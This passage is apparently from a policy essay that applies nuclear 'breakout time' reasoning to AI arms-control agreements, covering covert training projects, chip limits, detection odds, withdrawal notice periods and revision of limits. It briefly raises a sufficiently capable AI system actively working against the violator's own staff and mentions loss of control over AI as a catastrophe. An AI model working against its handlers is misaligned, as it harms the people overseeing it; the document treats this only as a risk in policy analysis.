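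Plan S, a stricter alternative, would stop AI progress for much longer, perhaps more than 25 years. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter proposed strengthening such a halt by destroying many of the existing chips and the factories that make them. A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but could make cheating more rewarding. A covert project with 100,000 chips, as in the base case, would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a real one under Plan S. By 2040, it might have made its methods 10 to 100 times better and be a few years from fully automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress.

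The commenter thought instead that a violator would be more dangerous under Plan A, because one that secretly got ahead could use its model to take control of some of the world's huge data centers, robots and drones. In a world that had given those up, the violator would have to build them first, and other governments would see the construction and bomb it. The commenter also put the chance that spies would expose a covert project at over 70 percent.

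Plan A makes it harder to get ahead, while Plan S makes a lead slower to exploit. Which matters more depends on how much a very capable model could do without new factories, and the commenter conceded that a model that could build an invincible army in a basement would be a serious problem. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's members had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

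Hardware wear also supports the commenter's position, at least for slow projects. The commenter understood that most AI chips fail after about five years. If so, a violator with 100,000 chips and no replacements could do about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in total. That is twelve times the base-case target, so wear would not stop a violator who needs only five months, though it might well stop one who needs a decade.

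### Stopping a violator that has succeeded

Once a state has a nuclear bomb, attacking that state risks nuclear retaliation. A violator with a newly trained model may have no comparable protection, because the model does nothing unless chips are running it. Other governments could cut power to the data center that houses the chips, disable it with a cyberattack or bomb it.

If such an attack left the base-case violator with only a copy of the weights and 16 chips, it would lose more than 99.9 percent of its capacity to run the model. For uses that need many chips, others could therefore still respond after training ends. Breakout time for uranium excludes the time needed to make a weapon because others may be unable to interfere during that period, but this reason is weaker for AI.

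Attacking a single site is no longer an option if copies of the model have already spread to chips elsewhere. An attack also becomes less viable if the model gives the violator a way to retaliate, for instance against the attackers' power grids. A government that waited until the violator reached the target would be betting that neither had happened.

### The violator's own risk

Uranium can injure the people who handle it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might actively work against them, and the violator's own staff would be the people closest to it. Under Plan A, AI systems from other companies and countries monitor lawful developers' models and refer anything suspicious to people. A covert project could not invite foreign monitors, and any chips it used for supervision would be unavailable for developing its AI further.

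The commenter who wanted to dismantle chip production argued that this danger removes much of the motive to cheat, because governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories would not want a secret superintelligence project. Another participant replied that more frightened governments would agree on a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. In two-player models, each side can gain power by developing AI somewhat beyond the level that is best for both.

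As an invented example, suppose a small step over the limit gives the violator an advantage worth 3, which its rival loses, and adds danger that each side counts as a loss of 2. The violator comes out ahead by 1, while the two sides together lose 4. If both were twice as afraid, each would count the danger as a loss of 4, and the step would not be worth taking. But they would then have agreed on a lower limit, where the danger added by the next step might again be a loss of only 2 for each side.

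The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The other participant agreed but said that honor is a separate reason from fear. Fear may still prevent the largest violations, since a government that expects superintelligence to destroy it gains nothing by building it first. Fear does less to stop a government from building a model slightly above the limit, and a series of such models could bring it close to the dangerous level without it ever deciding to go that far.

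The same discussion also covered the case where both governments learn of a method so efficient that each could secretly run superintelligent systems. The agreement would then hold only if each refused to use the method, knowing the other could be using it undetected. Governments would have to be much more afraid to do that than to sign an agreement whose violations the other side can see.

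## Which parts of breakout reasoning still work, and how to restate the measure for AI

Doubts about the target, the rate, the inputs and copying make the length of an AI breakout time uncertain, but they weaken the reasoning behind the measure much less. An agreement fails if a violator can finish before other governments discover the violation and stop it, whether the violator is enriching uranium or training a model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which applies the history of arms control to AI, makes the same point about timing. If inspectors find a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they have found it too late for governments to stop the violator.

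### Comparing limits and buying warning

Breakout reasoning also helps compare limits. The Iran negotiators could ask how much time each cut in centrifuges or uranium would add, and AI negotiators can ask the same about limits on chips and methods. In the example of the violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents, suppose the rest of the world triples the efficiency of its methods every year and every improvement leaks to the violator at once. An agreement could halve the violator's chips or stop the leaks.

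| Measure | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.9 months | 18 months |
| Halve the chips | 6.8 months | 25 months |
| Stop all leaks of new methods | 4.8 months | 48 months |

If the dangerous level is close, cutting chips adds far more time than stopping leaks does. If it is ten times further away, stopping leaks adds 30 months and halving the chips adds only seven. The durations are no more reliable than before, but a negotiator can still use the comparison to decide which limits to seek. A negotiator who thinks the dangerous level is close should bargain hardest over chips, and one who has no idea how close it is should seek limits on both chips and leaks.

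One can also judge an agreement by how much warning it gives, even if it prohibits very little. Daley's main example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would have to prepare for a complete surprise. He thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the country in the lead did expect that, it would lose by giving warning and would probably refuse.

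### The chance of acting too late

What does not carry over is a single reliable number. A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. All its inputs are assumptions.

Let detection plus response take six months, and let the best estimate of breakout time be 12 months. For a known breakout time, that would leave a margin of six months. Suppose instead that the true time follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 12 months, so that it is as likely to be half the estimate or less as double the estimate or more. The chance of acting too late is then

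P = Φ( ln(R / M) / ln k )

where R is detection plus response, M is the median breakout time, and k is the factor that corresponds to one standard deviation. Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given number of standard deviations.

If k is 1.2 for uranium, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true breakout time is between 10 and 14.4 months. This is close to the uncertainty in 2015 about the output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges, which was between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Six months is 3.8 standard deviations below the median, so the chance of acting too late is below 0.01 percent.

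For AI, setting k to 3 widens the same two-thirds range to between four months and three years. Six months is then 0.63 standard deviations below the median, so the chance of acting too late is about 26 percent. The best estimate and the response time are the same in both cases.

No study establishes that k is 3 for AI, but the choice is fairly modest, since a tenfold error in the target alone would be about two standard deviations. The value of 1.2 suits a country with inspectors in its uranium plants and an agreed target. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch's scenarios ran from 15 days to more than four years. If those were the two ends of a 95 percent range, k for Iran without inspectors would be about 3.2, roughly the same as the value used for AI in this example.

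The next table works backward from a chosen chance of acting too late to the median breakout time an agreement would need, assuming detection and response take six months.

| Accepted chance of acting too late | k = 1.2 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 5% | 8.1 months | 19 months | 37 months |
| 1% | 9.2 months | 30 months | 77 months |

An AI agreement would need a median of about three years to keep the risk at 5 percent, compared with a little over eight months for uranium. Cutting the risk from 5 to 1 percent would take about one more month for uranium and more than three more years for AI.

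The September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran agreement reaches a similar figure by rougher reasoning. It asks for two to three years so as to be confident of at least one, which is about how long slow institutions might need. It argues that an overestimate would be tolerable if three years turned out to be one, but not if one year turned out to be four months.

That reasoning is good, and the margin is adequate if a factor of three is close to the worst possible error. If a factor of three is only one standard deviation, an estimate of three years leaves a 16 percent chance that the true time is under a year, and an estimate of two years leaves a 26 percent chance. Being 95 percent sure of a full year would take an estimate of about six years. If governments need only six months, an estimate of about three years gives the same confidence.

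Governments could also act faster. With the median still at 12 months and k at 3, cutting the total time for detection and response from six months to two lowers the chance of acting too late from 26 percent to about 5 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for very fast detection, because near-real-time verification would force a party that breaks the agreement to complete its decisive step extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. But such verification would cover only chips that carry the equipment, so it would miss a concealed cluster built without it.

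MIRI's draft treaty is also meant to shorten the response. Its procedures, written by Scher and colleagues, give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the agreement's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. These deadlines are much tighter than the weeks and months in Heinonen's account of Iran. However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

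### Giving a range of probabilities

Negotiators could keep the idea of breakout time, and the smallest change they could make would be to publish probabilities instead of a single number. In the example above, a government would announce a best estimate of 12 months and a one-in-four chance that the true figure is under six. Legislators could then see the risk they were accepting, which they can't tell from the 12-month estimate alone.

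The weakness is that nobody can check a forecaster's spread, because no country has ever broken out of an AI agreement. The factor of 3 is as much a judgement as the median, and it matters more. With a factor of 2, the chance of acting too late would be 16 percent instead of 26.

A stated probability also reveals how much confidence costs. In Gan's model of a pause, monitoring catches a secret project at an average rate of m times a month. If the violator needs w months to catch up, it escapes detection throughout that period with probability e^(−mw). Keeping this probability below a tolerated level β therefore requires

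m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

Gan's follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause, so a 5 percent tolerance requires a detection rate of 0.25 a month, or one detection every four months on average. That is about four and a half times the highest rate that both countries would pay for in Gan's baseline. Gan's agreement can hold without such confidence because it only has to make cheating unprofitable. A government that regards a successful breakout as a catastrophe would want the higher rate, but on these numbers the other side would not share the cost.

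### Measuring time to an amount of compute

Another option is to estimate the time to a stated amount of compute instead of the time to a dangerous capability. The 4.8 months in the base case would then mean only that 100,000 chips can perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Inspectors could check this if they knew the number of chips and how hard the operator could run them.

This removes much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for smuggled chips in China, 290,000 to 1.6 million, corresponds to a k of about 1.7. If the chip count were the only unknown, the chance of acting too late in the example would fall from 26 to about 9 percent. Daley also defends monitoring training compute for now, but only as a warning indicator that he expects will need replacing as the technology changes.

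But part of the improvement is only apparent, because the uncertainty about what is dangerous has moved from the calculation to the choice of the stated amount. That amount would also have to fall as methods improve, and detection gets harder as it falls. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the clusters that inspectors must watch become three times smaller each year too. The base-case violator's 100,000 chips draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling. After two years of such progress, about 11,000 chips could do the same job in the same time, drawing less than 8 megawatts.

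Small sites are a serious problem for inspectors. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, data centers differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment, and below a certain size they become much harder to distinguish. Even large data centers are not well counted. One estimate the review cites puts the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide.

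Epoch AI has used public sources to locate facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and to trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. That leaves 4.5 million with no known owner, about 45 times the number held by the base-case violator. Governments with subpoenas and intelligence services should be able to trace more. *How to Catch a GPU* also notes that if an agreement could stop chips from entering unmonitored channels, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. That would help a great deal, provided the first search was thorough and nobody found a way to do more with fewer chips.

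### Measuring time to overtake lawful projects

If the concern is a violator's advantage over others, negotiators could ask how long the violator would need to overtake the best lawful project. Gan's catch-up time is a version of this measure. This measure does not require a definition of dangerous AI, and it changes with what everyone else is doing.

Gan's results also show how such a measure can mislead. A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's calibration, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The time to overtake is then infinite, so the agreement looks perfectly safe by this measure.

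Yet when Gan's leader proceeds at roughly this pace while the follower races, the model still gives a 72 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent when both race. Gan counts either a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI as a catastrophe. These probabilities follow from the scenario's assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but the small difference between them illustrates that staying ahead of a rival does little to reduce a danger that comes from the technology itself. Likewise, a violator that never overtakes anyone could still build a model that helps it make a pathogen.

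The measure also works badly between near equals. A follower six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12, if it has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research. If the two start level, the time to overtake is zero, because any secret progress puts the violator ahead. Negotiators would then have to decide how large a lead is decisive, which raises the same difficulty as defining a dangerous level. Gan finds that if six months' progress is decisive, no pause between equals can be sustained at the baseline monitoring cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months' progress, the agreement holds for about a year.

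A leader that is overtaken may not have lost. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and passes the paused leader. The leader resumes after the pause and is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. In that case, the follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something decisive with it.

### Revising the limits after a leak

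Negotiators could keep the breakout time fixed and adjust the limits instead of changing the measure. If a leaked method halves the compute needed for a dangerous model, halving the number of chips each party may hold restores the original time. Unlike the trade-offs in the Iran talks, these adjustments would continue after the agreement was signed.

Under the September proposal, if someone leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient, the governing authority would consider ordering the destruction of the strongest permitted model and reverting to the previous one. If someone publishes the weights of a model above the limit, the authority would lower the number of chips any one party may hold.

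MIRI's draft contains slower procedures for the same purpose. Its technical body can test models trained within the limits to see whether a given amount of compute now yields more ability than before. It can then change the thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoes this. The council also holds a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues suspect that this interval may be too long, and the arithmetic supports them. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 27 between conferences.

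Regular revision keeps an agreement up to date but could also make it less stable. If a revision required destroying the strongest permitted model, it would hurt the company and country that own the model, while a country that relies on published models would lose nothing. A country that was behind might therefore gain by leaking a method to prompt such a revision. Finke sees a similar danger in a rule that would relax limits after a period without AI accidents, since anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident.

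Expecting a cut could also do harm. A company that thinks it may have to delete its best model next year has a reason to hide a copy now, and a government that expects a lower chip limit has a reason to hide some of its chips. Those hidden copies and chips would shorten the breakout time that the revision was supposed to protect.

Each revision also reopens the question of who gains from the agreement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting it as technology, leaders and relative power change. He was criticising Plan A, and he notes that its own analysis gives about a 48 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. His objection is stronger against an agreement whose terms change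 whenever a method leaks.

Negotiators could try to avoid repeated bargaining by agreeing on a formula at the start. The chip limit might fall automatically in proportion to the measured gain in efficiency, but negotiators would then argue about the measurement. Epoch AI's 80 percent range for the yearly gain is 2 to 50 times, so after one year the formula could cut each country's chips by anywhere from half to 98 percent. No government would give up 98 percent of its chips on evidence that weak, and one that did not want to give up half could easily find an expert to dispute the figure.

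A more promising approach is to make staying in the agreement worth more as the limits tighten. Gan considers a pause in which both countries also commit to the same safety research and let each other verify it. Because the research makes cooperation safer, each country has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, this extends how long cooperation can last from 18.9 to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Both are well short of Plan A's five-year pause.

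### Notice periods

Treaty withdrawal rules already use a modest form of breakout reasoning. A country that wants to leave a treaty openly must usually announce it in advance, so that the others have time to react. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required six, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

MIRI's draft also sets a 12-month withdrawal period, and it adds a condition that Scher and colleagues say goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. During that period, the departing country must remove its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them, under the other members' supervision. If the rule worked, the country's breakout time would be longer after it left than before, because it would have to rebuild its AI industry first.

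A government that has decided to race seems unlikely to give up its chips when it leaves an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite UN sanctions. They suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or moving important data centers to third countries that could seize them. Plan A contains a similar idea, and Friedman objects that vulnerable data centers would tempt governments to strike first, or to act on a false alarm, before they lost the chance.

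Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a data center, to address a different fear, that a country outside the agreement will catch up. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free to leave before that country finishes building. Long notice protects the members who remain, but it also delays a member with a good reason to leave.

A four-month notice period is short by historical standards. In a study Finke cites, about 28 percent of 86 international agreements had notice periods of four months or less. The four-month figure depends on the assumed size of the data center. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and using that instead would have given the same notice period as MIRI's draft. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

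In the base case, four months' notice is quite useful when a country withdraws openly, but it adds nothing against a covert violator. If a country announces its departure, lets inspectors watch its 100,000 chips until the notice expires and only then begins to train, the other governments have nearly nine months before it reaches 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is longer than the six months assumed for detection and response, and they need no time for detection.

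### How much risk to accept

None of these methods can determine whether a 5 percent chance of acting too late is low enough. Governments faced a similar choice in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

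According to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections also had a drawback, because they gave the other side opportunities to spy. The two countries also disagreed on other points, and the talks did not produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

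Better science narrowed such disputes but did not end them. A country could weaken the seismic signal of an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and argued that any remaining chance of undetected cheating was too much. Supporters stressed how hard this would be to do and what would happen to a country that was caught.

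An AI agreement would invite the same arguments about how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects these arguments to be self-reinforcing. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI worsens both the fear and the doubt, because software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of records can also extract a company's secrets from them.

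He recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring over two decades, and negotiators later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Joint tests for AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. In the worked example, joint tests that reduced k from 3 to 2 would cut the median breakout time needed for a 5 percent risk from 37 months to 19. A government that insisted on a 1 percent risk would still need a median of 30 months.
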